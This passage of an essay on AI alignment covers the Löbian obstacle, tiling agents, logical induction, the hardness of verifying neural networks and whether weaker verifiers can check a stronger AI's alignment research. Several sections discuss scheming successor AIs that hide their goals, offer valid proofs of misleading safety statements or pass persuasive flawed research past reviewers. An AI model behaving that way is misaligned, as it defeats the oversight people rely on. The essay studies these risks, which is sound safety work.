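6. Since T has now proved L, it also proves □L.
7. From □L → φ and □L, it follows that φ.

The argument works for any φ, including "0 = 1", so if T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove that 0 = 1. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so T would prove everything and be useless as a guide to action. A consistent theory therefore can't prove in general that what it proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the resulting difficulty for self-modifying agents the Löbian obstacle.

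Applying Löb's theorem to 0 = 1 also gives Gödel's older second incompleteness theorem. A consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, because that would mean proving that it never proves 0 = 1.

### A parent, a successor and a water tank

Suppose a parent agent looks after a 100-litre tank that now contains 60 litres, and its goal is to keep the tank from ever overflowing. It is considering handing control to a successor that can plan a whole year of pumping and draining, but there are far more possible schedules than the parent could examine. The successor's program starts a schedule only after proving in T that the level will stay at or below 100 litres.

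For the schedule "add 30 litres and stop", the parent doesn't have to trust the successor's proof, because it can prove for itself that 60 + 30 is no more than 100.

The schedule "add 50 litres and stop" would bring the level to 110 litres. The parent can easily prove that this schedule is unsafe, but it also has to prove that the successor will not choose it. The successor would choose it only if T proved that 110 is no more than 100. Anyone who trusts arithmetic knows that there is no such proof, but the parent has to prove this in T. Since T proves that 110 is more than 100, it would be inconsistent if it also proved the opposite. The parent would therefore in effect have to prove that T is consistent, which it can't do in T.

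The parent might avoid this problem by doing more work. If the successor searches for proofs for at most an hour, the parent could run the whole search and confirm that it finds no proof for the 50-litre schedule. The search is finite, so T can prove its result. But the parent would have to do the same for every other schedule that it can't itself prove safe, and would end up doing most of the successor's work. Vinge's principle and Löb's theorem together cause the difficulty. The parent can't examine the successor's choices one at a time because there are too many, and it can't approve them all at once because T would then have to prove that whatever it proves is true.

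So the parent refuses to build a successor that is in fact exactly as safe as itself. That only wastes a good successor, but the obvious fix would lead the parent to accept unsafe ones. If designers added a rule saying that everything the agent's theory proves is true, including what it proves using this rule, the theory would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem. It would then prove every statement, including that adding 50 litres is safe and that any successor leads to the goal.

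### How far the obstacle reaches

The result shows that a consistent agent that acts only on proofs in a theory containing basic arithmetic can't use this general inference to approve a successor that acts on proofs in the same theory. Researchers have proposed several other arguments that might still work, including some based on theories that justify trust in one another but not in themselves.

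The derivation doesn't depend on the capability gap. Löb's theorem stops the parent from approving a faster successor, and it would also stop the parent from approving an exact copy of itself running at the same speed. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) similarly observes that an agent considering whether to rewrite its own code can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound. The obstacle is therefore a limit on self-trust, and it isn't evidence that weaker minds can't judge stronger ones.

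It also depends on the successor being free to act on proofs that nobody else has seen. If the successor has to hand over each proof before acting, the parent can check it line by line and accept the conclusion as its own, without trusting T in general. Weaver likewise finds it easier to justify a second agent that may only think than one that may also act. But checking makes the successor slower, since every action has to wait for the parent to read a proof that might be enormously long.

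Replacing arithmetic with another idealized account of belief doesn't automatically help, because the proof of Löb's theorem uses only a few properties of □, and many standard logics of knowledge and belief share them. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several of the logics most common in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent once agents can form sentences that refer to their own beliefs. The paper also constructs two logics that avoid this, so the obstacle comes from particular sets of assumptions and not from self-reflection itself.

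The evidence on probabilistic reasoning is mixed. The MIRI agenda reports that many of the same obstacles carry over to early attempts to combine logic with probability. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* gives a more hopeful view of heuristic estimators, which would turn arguments that fall short of proof into numerical estimates. An estimator that trusted itself would raise its estimate of a quantity when it learned that a good argument for a higher figure exists, even without seeing the argument. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes such self-trust as plausible and reports no sign that Löb's theorem rules it out. But no such estimator has been designed, and nobody yet has a clear picture of how one would work.

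Löb's theorem prevents a theory from proving its own soundness, but it does not prevent a parent from proving many narrower things about a successor. Some later writers draw a broader conclusion. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Löbian obstacle as forbidding full certification of a successor, which is right if certification means a theory proving its own soundness. The paper sensibly adds that such constraints limit self-improvement without ruling it out, and it accepts approximate trust over a limited period.

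People have approximate trust in most things, including mathematics. Mathematicians rely on Peano arithmetic, although it can't prove its own consistency, because its axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers and more than a century of use has produced no contradiction. These are good reasons, though neither is a proof in Peano arithmetic. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers understood how the machine searched but had no proof that it would beat anyone.

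Deep Blue's programmers had a large advantage over anyone judging a modern AI system, because they had written the program's criterion for choosing moves themselves. In the formal model, the parent likewise learns the successor's goal and rule by reading its program. A successor trained as a neural network has no line of code that specifies its goal. Agent N would have to infer the goal from the successor's behaviour, training and internal activity, and a scheming successor would try to make it infer the wrong one. The formal work assumes the first step of the parent's argument and gets stuck at the third, but with a trained successor the verifier may be unable to complete even the first step.

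## What can be proved about a successor

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from giving general approval to a successor that acts on proofs in the agent's own theory, but the agent can trust a weaker theory. Call ordinary arithmetic T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every statement φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, T₃ adds them about T₂, and so on. If T₀ is sound, every theory in the series is too.

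A parent that uses T₁ can hand control of the water tank to a successor that uses T₀. T₁ proves that whatever T₀ proves about the tank is true, so a successor that waits for a proof in T₀ that a schedule is safe will never choose one that makes the tank overflow. The parent therefore doesn't have to rule out bad schedules one at a time.

This trust lasts for only a fixed number of generations. An agent that starts with T₃ can build a T₂ agent, which can build a T₁ agent, which can build a T₀ agent, but the T₀ agent can't approve any successor of this kind. Each generation may think faster than its parent, but its axioms are weaker, so it can never prove some things that its parent could. Extending the series downwards forever doesn't work either. If every theory proves that the next one is consistent, and arithmetic can prove that the series has this pattern, then Gödel's second incompleteness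 theorem implies that all of the theories are inconsistent.

This limit is less serious than it sounds for a chain of ten or twenty AI models, since developers could start with T₂₀. It matters more for the agents Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had in mind, which might rewrite themselves any number of times.

### A theory with an unspecified number in it

Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, found a way for the series to continue indefinitely with a single theory. The technique, called parametric polymorphism, adds to arithmetic a symbol κ (kappa) that stands for some whole number which the theory never specifies. The resulting theory, Tκ, has an extra axiom for every statement φ about κ:

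κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1))

If κ is above zero and Tκ proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns a theory in which proving a statement implies that same statement, and here the proof implies the statement only with κ − 1 in place of κ.

The axioms are safe to add. If κ is 0, they impose no condition, so everything that Tκ proves is true when κ is 0. If κ is 1, the axioms require only this result, so they are true, and so is everything that Tκ proves. The same argument covers 2, 3 and every later number.

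Suppose a parent agent acts only if Tκ proves that the tank will not overflow during the next κ hours. It plans to hand over control in an hour to a successor with the same theory and rule. The parent can check the first hour itself. Because the successor will act only on a proof of safety for κ hours, the parent can conclude that the tank will be safe for κ − 1 hours after the handover. The two periods add up to the κ hours that the parent's rule requires. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, without the axioms getting weaker. Since κ can be any number, the proofs can cover any finite period.

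This technique works for a goal that an agent can maintain hour by hour, such as keeping the tank from overflowing. It fails if the goal is to clean the tank at some point. The parent can conclude from the successor's proof only that someone will clean the tank if κ is above zero. Tκ can't prove that κ is above zero, because everything it proves must also be true when κ is 0. The technique also doesn't cover a successor that reasons in some other way, and it's hard to see why any agent would reason about κ except to avoid Löb's theorem.

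### The procrastination paradox

The failure with cleaning the tank has a benefit, because an agent that could rely on its successors for such goals might never achieve them. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button but has no deadline, and will wait if waiting is good enough. Suppose it also has the unlimited trust in its successors that Löb's theorem rules out. It knows that tomorrow's agent will act only after proving that someone will press the button. It trusts that whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true, so it concludes that the button will get pressed anyway and does nothing today. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way about the day after, as does every later agent, so no one ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

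A deadline prevents agents from putting off a job forever, because the last agent before the deadline can't leave it to a later one. A descending series of theories also prevents this, because the agent that uses T₀ can't pass the job on. A good solution to the Löbian obstacle has to let an agent approve sound successors while blocking the reasoning that lets each agent leave the job to the next. This is difficult because the approval and the reasoning both depend on the belief that a later agent's conclusions are true.

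Something similar could happen in a chain of AI models that don't use formal proofs. If each generation leaves the hardest safety question to its successor because the successor will be smarter, the question may never be answered, even though each decision looks reasonable.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent could also settle for high confidence in its successor's conclusions. The usual laws of probability don't help here, because they assume that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, often long before anyone proves or disproves the statements.

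"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70 percent means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 70 cents. Roughly, a logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no trader can exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount and using a strategy that a computer can work out in a reasonable time. If the reasoner kept overpricing some recognizable type of statement, a trader could make unlimited profit by selling shares in those statements.

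Many useful properties follow from this requirement. For example, when n is large, a logical inductor learns to give about a 10 percent chance to the claim that the nth digit of π is 7, assuming that no quick method predicts the digits. For any length that a program can compute, however large, it also eventually becomes almost certain that no arithmetic proof of that length or shorter leads to a contradiction. But it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length. In the tank example, the parent could be practically sure that its successor would not find a proof in favour of the 50-litre schedule, even though it couldn't prove this.

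A logical inductor also trusts its own future beliefs. In rough form, the self-trust theorem is:

𝔼_now(φ | ℙ_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

Suppose the reasoner now thinks that φ is unlikely, and someone asks how likely φ would be if the reasoner were later to believe it with more than 95 percent confidence. It will answer with a figure of at least about 95 percent. The exact statement is:

𝔼ₙ[𝟙(φₙ) · Ind(ℙ_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ · 𝔼ₙ[Ind(ℙ_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)]

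Here n is today and f(n) is a later day. 𝔼ₙ is the reasoner's expectation today, and ℙ_f(n)(φₙ) is the probability it will assign to φₙ on the later day. 𝟙(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 1 if the later probability is clearly above pₙ, 0 if it is not above pₙ, and between 0 and 1 if it is only just above. ≳ means "at least, up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows".

Ind changes gradually in order to handle self-reference. One example is the sentence "on day f(n), the reasoner will give this sentence a probability below 50 percent". If the reasoner gives it exactly 50 percent on that day, the sentence is false, so today's reasoner should not defer to that belief. The theorem allows such exceptions, which is how a logical inductor can have something close to the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a proof system.

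The theorem has serious limits for a verifier. It describes what happens eventually, over an endless sequence of statements, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how fast this happens are poor. It guarantees nothing about a particular statement on a particular day, but a verifier has to judge one successor before a deadline. The later reasoner in the theorem is also the same program after more thinking, whereas agent N+1 would be a different program, possibly with different goals. Accurate beliefs wouldn't make it safe, and if it were scheming, better judgement about mathematics would make it more dangerous.

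### Recent work on tiling

Some later research on tiling drops proofs and asks when an agent that maximizes expected utility would choose to leave its own way of making decisions unchanged. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned set of research notes, starts from a 2025 result that assumes the agent knows exactly what its future self will regard as the best choice. The notes allow an error of up to ε in that knowledge and find that the error in the conclusion is no larger. An agent whose estimate is off by at most 0.01 would never see a gain of more than 0.01 from changing itself. But the same limit on the error has to hold for every change the agent might make, and an agent would probably make its largest errors about the designs least like its own. The limit also has to shrink to zero as the agent learns for the agent to become fully stable. The notes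 are unreviewed, so they are weak support for any of these claims.

Full self-modification may also be unnecessary. The alignment researcher Abram Demski has continued to develop the tiling agenda, and a reader commenting on his post *Seeking Collaborators* argues for assuming a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm. The AI could still become very powerful, but one layer of the system would never change, so nobody would have to prove that it could safely replace itself. This would avoid much of the difficulty with Löb's theorem, but it would also exclude successors with a fundamentally new design unless people or an outside system verified the change.

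### How hard it is to prove things about neural networks

The agents in the tiling literature have readable programs, which trained neural networks lack. Several recent papers examine how hard it is to prove anything about these networks.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. In this version, each position in the text takes information from exactly one other position at a time, rather than from a weighted mixture of many. A verifier might want to know whether any input makes the network give a certain answer, such as "yes" to a forbidden action. This problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm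 can solve it in less than double exponential time.

This is because a small network can recognize very long patterns. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct networks that accept an input only if it contains a correct record of a huge counting process. For a network whose size grows only modestly with n, the shortest accepted input can have at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 9, that is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They also show that deciding whether two such networks accept exactly the same inputs is equally hard. So in the worst case, a verifier can't feasibly confirm that even a slightly altered model behaves exactly like one it has already approved.

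No real system would receive an input that long. But a limit on length doesn't make exhaustive testing practical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible inputs of just 1,000 tokens. The proof also applies only to networks that can keep very large counters, and some types of transformer that can't do this may be easier to verify.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) applies older results of this kind to alignment. Deciding whether a simple feedforward network satisfies an alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that stays fast as networks grow. For architectures that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable, so no method always gives the right answer, however long it runs. Agarwal accepts that only the NP-hardness result applies to deployed language models, because their memory and precision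 are limited.

Agarwal concludes that no verification method can be sound (it never approves a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and fast at the same time. A method can have any two of these properties. Some existing tools give exact answers about small networks but may take exponential time. Others are fast and never approve a bad network, but their guarantee covers only a limited range of inputs. A method that approves every system is fast and complete, but it is useless because it also approves the misaligned ones.

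Part of the argument assumes that a fast verifier judges a system only by trying inputs. Agarwal's example is a system that answers 1 when its input is above some threshold, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only on inputs between those numbers, so a verifier that tests 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9 can't tell them apart. But a verifier that could read the threshold in the system's code would immediately know whether the system is aligned. This part of the argument shows only that a limited number of tests can't prove alignment. It doesn't show that inspection must fail, and Agent N can inspect its successor's weights.

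Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. On this view, having a second AI supervise the first, as in a chain of verifiers, doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a fully general AI must itself be fully general and would need verification too. Melo and colleagues (2025) had argued that developers could avoid undecidability by using only finite systems that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this makes one fixed system checkable in principle but gives no guarantee about what the system turns itself into.

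Verifying one fixed system at a time might be enough for the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, because each agent's abilities stay the same after release. The argument about supervisors rules out a chain in which every link has an unconditional mathematical guarantee, but the plan doesn't include such a chain, since people have to trust Agent 0 on other grounds.

### Building a system so that it can be proved safe

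These results all concern either the worst case or methods that must work for every system. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, is pessimistic about general guarantees but accepts that the results don't rule out restricted systems that are easier to verify. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, but programmers prove particular sorting programs correct by writing them in a way that makes the proof manageable.

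Developers can't choose a successor's weights this way, because training produces them. But they could put a small, provable program between the network and the world. In the tank example, the successor could be an incomprehensible neural network that proposes schedules, while a short program adds up the litres and rejects any schedule that goes above 100. The proof would only need to cover the short program and the tank, not the network.

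A programme called guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, extends this idea to much more complicated settings. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For the tank, the world model might include the pump's margin of error and the chance of a stuck valve, and the guarantee might be that the probability of an overflow within a year is below one in a million.

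Such a guarantee would be much stronger than a good test record because it would cover untested situations. But as Großmann points out, it depends on the specification and the world model. If rain can get in through the roof and the model omits rain, the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid. Modelling a tank is a modest engineering job, but no one has the model needed for a research agent with internet access. That model would have to cover computers, companies and people, including people the agent might persuade to act on its behalf.

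This approach is attractive for a weaker verifier because checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding one takes extraordinary ability. Agent N could therefore ask the successor to write the proof, however capable or untrustworthy that successor was. A bigger capability gap might lead to longer proofs, but each step would be no harder to check.

### Self-modifications that carry proofs

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies this division of labour to systems that modify themselves. A proposer suggests a change to the system, called the substrate, and gives evidence for the change. A gate then accepts or rejects it. The proposer could be a person, a language model or a search program, and nobody has to trust it. Ideally, the gate is small and mechanical, such as the core program of a proof checker.

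In Amin's example, the substrate is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the programs it runs can change its rules. Programs in this language put the operation first, so (+ 1 2) gives 3. One proposed change makes a number in first position mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate accepts this change because it comes with a proof that the new interpreter is a "conservative extension" of the old one, meaning roughly that whatever worked before still gives the same result. Another proposed change would double every numerical result. No such proof exists for it, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6 instead of 3, so the gate rejects the change before it takes effect. Programs can also change the gate's criteria, but only if another gate one level up approves.

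The design avoids the Löbian obstacle because the proof checker doesn't have to prove its own soundness. People trust it for other reasons, including its small size. This is close to the fixed layer that Demski's commenter had in mind.

The gate proves much less than a verifier would need to know about a successor. A conservative extension preserves old results but lets the new system do almost anything where the old one had no answer, and those are the important cases for a more capable successor. If Agent N can't design a virus and Agent N+1 can, a proof that Agent N+1 preserves all of Agent N's successful behaviour doesn't cover the new ability. A proof can also refer to the interpreter's rules because they have precise meanings, whereas a new round of training changes billions of weights whose individual meanings nobody knows.

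*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) comes closer to current AI systems by placing tighter limits on what can change. The agent keeps its base model frozen and can change only the software around the model and a small add-on that steers it. Each change must pass a statistical gate, which issues a certificate and uses part of a fixed error budget. According to the paper, such gates can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces. This restriction may be reasonable for improving an existing agent, but it excludes the large jump in ability that makes a successor hard to verify.

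### Saying what the proof should be about

All these methods need a precise statement to prove. "The water never rises above 100 litres" is precise, but it poorly describes what the tank's owners want. A successor could satisfy it by draining the tank and leaving the town without water. The owners could add a minimum level, a limit on electricity use and a rule about water quality, but a sufficiently capable successor might still meet every condition with a schedule nobody wanted.

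Großmann doubts that human values in general form a single fixed target that could be written down. People disagree about what an AI should aim for, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and their values change, partly because of the AI systems they use. The right answer can also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. Helping a drug company improve how two proteins bind might be harmless today but become dangerous once someone discovers a pathogen that relies on a similar interaction.

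A verifier could avoid some of this by proving only that the successor isn't scheming, which doesn't require a complete theory of human values. But someone would have to turn "covertly pursues a hidden objective" into a mathematical statement about a network's weights, and nobody knows how. Narrower statements are easier to write, for example that a system can't send data to any computer outside an approved list. Developers may well be able to prove such things about the software around a successor, but those proofs wouldn't show what the successor will try to do with the access it has.

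The successor can't safely fill this gap. Agent N can accept a proof from a system it doesn't trust, but it shouldn't also let that system choose the statement to be proved. A scheming successor could give a valid proof of a statement that sounds like a guarantee of safety but still leaves the successor free to act against the people relying on it.

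## Whether checking alignment research is easier than producing it

A simple program can check every step of a formal proof, but no such program exists for most alignment research, which consists of experiments, training methods and arguments. A weaker verifier could still use a stronger system's ideas if it can recognize a good alignment method that it could not have invented. People would need the same ability to use research by Agent N that they could not have done themselves.

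Leike's 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gives as one reason for optimism that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, including alignment research. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said this is why AI could take over parts of alignment research. Christiano made a stronger claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He wrote that in his experience of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

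### Sudoku, physics and graphics chips

Computer science has an exact version of the idea that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Roughly, a problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. To check a finished Sudoku grid, for example, a person only has to confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. Filling in the grid can take a long search, and no known method stays fast as grids get larger. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

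The Sudoku analogy is weaker than it looks. A Sudoku solution can be verified with 27 checks because the puzzle's rules are written down, but nobody has an equivalent set of checks for a claim like "this training method will keep a superhuman system honest".

NP also concerns claims that something exists, which the producer can prove by presenting an example. A safety claim usually says that something doesn't exist, such as an input that would make the successor turn on its users. One such input would refute the claim, and even a weak verifier could confirm that it works. But if nobody produces one, either none exists or nobody has found it. A weaker verifier is therefore much better at recognizing a flaw it is shown than at recognizing that a method has none.

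Science and engineering are closer comparisons to alignment research, since nobody has written down all their rules either. Physicists who could never have invented general relativity can confirm that it gives the right orbit for Mercury. A customer who can't design a graphics chip can test one by timing programs on it. In both examples, though, much of the checking consists of measurement.

Christiano accepts that alignment differs here. He expects companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it in time. He thinks people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions, but he still expects experiments on weaker systems to teach researchers a lot.

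### Not knowing what to ask

Yudkowsky doubts that people could verify an AI's contributions to alignment research at all. He asks how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could be justified in trusting an AI they have trained to produce arguments they approve of.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks this dispute explains most of his disagreement with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. Wentworth argues that in many fields the main difficulty is knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, which takes expertise. For example, a homeowner can see that the new lights work but may not know to ask whether the wire behind the wall is thick enough for the current.

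If a verifier has never thought of a particular way for a model to evade a test, it will not check whether a proposed method prevents that evasion. It then fails to recognize a bad solution for the same reason it couldn't have produced a good one.

Even experts who know what to ask miss flaws. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Kempe was trying to get it right, and an author who wanted to hide a flaw could presumably have hidden it better.

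Checking is sometimes harder than producing. Anyone with a laptop can choose two 500-digit prime numbers and multiply them, but someone who sees only the product has no known practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The check becomes easy if the producer shares the two primes, so a lot depends on what the producer is willing and able to show. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, maintains that evaluation is easier in academic research, including alignment research. Academic authors can at least share their data and code.

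Much of the argument conflates a weaker claim with a much stronger one. The weaker claim, that judging research takes less skill than producing it, is probably true of most alignment research. The stronger claim is that a competent judge will catch nearly all research that looks good but isn't. The plan for a chain of verifiers depends on something close to the stronger claim, because a single false acceptance could be disastrous.

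People who think checking is easier than producing can reply that convincing fakes are also hard to make. A firm would probably find it harder to build a chip that passed every benchmark but was useless in practice than to build a good chip. This reply is strong when the tests are demanding, but much weaker when the fake only has to be a plausible argument.

### From crisp tasks to hard-to-supervise ones

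The answer therefore varies from task to task, and Bowkis and colleagues classify tasks on a scale taken partly from Leike. A task is crisp if it has clear criteria of success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. It is fuzzy if the criteria are hard to specify and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, hardly anyone could write down what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognize one at once. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if people tend to make the same mistakes when judging it.

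| Task | What shows whether the work is good | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a formally stated theorem | A proof checker accepts or rejects it | Crisp |
| Writing an experiment's code | Running it, testing it and reading it | Mostly crisp |
| Reducing how often a model fails a fixed honesty test | The score | Crisp |
| Deciding whether a model's reply is rude | Readers mostly agree | Fuzzy, easy to supervise |
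| Deciding whether a strange transcript shows a hidden aim | Experts read it and may disagree | Fuzzy, often hard to supervise |
| Judging whether a test on a small model carries over to a large one | Nothing, until the large model is in use | Hard to supervise |

AI is advancing quickly on crisp tasks. *OEIS Open* (2026) covers 492 open conjectures that earlier researchers had formalized. A simple AI agent resolved 147 of them at a cost of $50 per conjecture. With a budget of $200 per conjecture, the best models resolved 43 to 44 percent of a random subset, which would be about 216 of the full set. To rely on such a proof, a verifier still has to judge whether the formal statement captures the meaning of the original conjecture, which is a small fuzzy task.

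Researchers can also turn parts of alignment into well-defined tasks. In 2026 Anthropic did this for ten alignment failures, each with a target model and a scoring metric. The sycophancy metric, for example, penalizes a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, for deferring to a user's stated belief instead of the truth. An AI researcher can try hundreds of remedies and see which one improves the score. But the score doesn't show whether the remedy would work on a model hundreds of times larger, or whether it stopped sycophancy in general or only on the test examples.

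Most real projects mix the two. An automated search for misbehaviour ends in a crisp count of incidents, but according to Bowkis and colleagues, somebody has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret each transcript and how to present the results. A verifier that checks only the code will miss a bad choice in any of these.

Human scientists are not reliable judges of hard-to-supervise questions either. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave up this belief only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues also expect alignment tasks to become harder to supervise over time, as more capable agents design more elaborate experiments and the number of ways to misbehave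 grows.

### What reviewers let through

Even reviewers who are good at catching errors can end up accepting mostly bad work. Suppose a share r of the submitted research is sound. Reviewers pass sound work with probability α and flawed work with probability β. The share of accepted work that is sound is then:

rα / (rα + (1 − r)β)

If 300 of 1,000 submissions are sound (r = 0.3), reviewers who accept 90 percent of sound work (α = 0.9) and 10 percent of flawed work (β = 0.1) will accept 270 sound submissions and 70 flawed ones. Sound work then makes up 79 percent of what they accept. If β rises to 0.5, they accept 350 flawed submissions instead of 70, and that share drops to 44 percent.

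Training can cause that rise. If developers reward an AI for research that reviewers approve, the AI learns to avoid the errors they catch. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the remaining errors will be the kind people don't spot. A reader's comment on Leike's original proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, makes the same objection and concludes that evaluation isn't really easier than generation when the main problem is selection for work that looks good.

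That goes a bit too far, because the same training may also make more of the research sound. An AI can respond to criticism of a weak experiment by running a better one or by describing the weak one more persuasively. With β at 0.5, the share of submissions that are sound would have to rise from 30 to about 68 percent for 79 percent of accepted work to be sound again. That could easily happen on crisp tasks, since the surest way to get a proof past a proof checker is to prove the theorem. On hard-to-supervise tasks, persuasion may be easier than improving the research.

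By the same formula, better reviewing would help most by reducing β. If reviewers never rejected sound work but β stayed at 0.5, the share of accepted work that is sound would rise only from 44 to 46 percent. Reaching 95 percent with the original r and α would require reducing β to about 0.02. Requiring approval from a second reviewer with the same error rates would raise the share from 44 to 58 percent if the two made mistakes independently, but would not change it if they always made the same mistakes.

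Review does harm if flawed work looks better to reviewers than sound work. This can happen because honest research on a hard question often comes with awkward caveats, which an imitation can leave out. Suppose 30 percent of submissions are sound, and reviewers pass 50 percent of the sound work and 60 percent of the flawed work. About 26 percent of accepted work would then be sound, compared with 30 percent if reviewers had accepted submissions at random.

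### How well reviewers catch errors now

Nobody has measured α and β for alignment research, but there is some evidence from related fields. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 five problems from their own area of mathematics, which studies how to choose the best set of items when each added item tends to be worth less than the one before. They intended the problems to be ones a good student could solve in a day. GPT-5 produced nearly correct solutions to three. In one of these, it refuted the conjecture Feldman and Karbasi had in mind and proved a different result.

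Its proofs for the other two problems were wrong but initially looked plausible, even convincing. The two mathematicians found the deep flaws only when they went through the proofs in detail. They were specialists checking answers to crisp questions they had written themselves, and β still depended heavily on how long they spent on each proof. Checking took so much work that they limited the study to five problems and one model, whereas an alignment programme might produce thousands of results.

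Formal proof now offers a way round this problem in mathematics, but open-ended research has no such remedy. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked researchers who had written that paper to grade the result like a conference submission. They did this with two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting changes in the character of the data fed to a certain kind of model. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and additional computing power for experiments.

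The agent did all the engineering without trouble, but the human authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the second project, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "huge leap". The same leap would be dangerous in an alignment report if its writer looked for signs of scheming in six places, found none and declared the successor safe.

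The AI reviewers seemed to do fairly well. The agents had to submit their drafts to outside reviewing tools and to another copy of the model acting as a referee. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the referee never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts raised later, including the huge leap. But it listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

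Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how accurate the AI referee was. Both papers were bad, so a referee that rejected everything would have the same record. The result suggests that β in the formula is low but gives no information about α.

The study has other limits. It covers only two papers, and the graders had their own favoured answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, so the choice of model probably doesn't fully explain the failures. The agents don't seem to have hidden anything. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented data, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Reviewers therefore had about the easiest version of the task, checking obviously weak papers for honest mistakes.

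Human review isn't a high standard for comparison. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. These experiments measured consistency rather than correctness, but when two committees disagree about whether to accept a paper, they can't both be right.

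### Judging the work and judging its author

Reviewers usually know something about the author as well as the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. For a string theory textbook, evaluating the output means trying to follow the physics, while evaluating the process means asking about the reputations of the professors who wrote it and whether other physicists had reviewed it.

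Most judgements combine the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective hears a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi and believes it, partly because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent such a story. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. So a careful, consistent safety argument should reassure Agent N less when it comes from Agent N+1 than from an ordinary human researcher.

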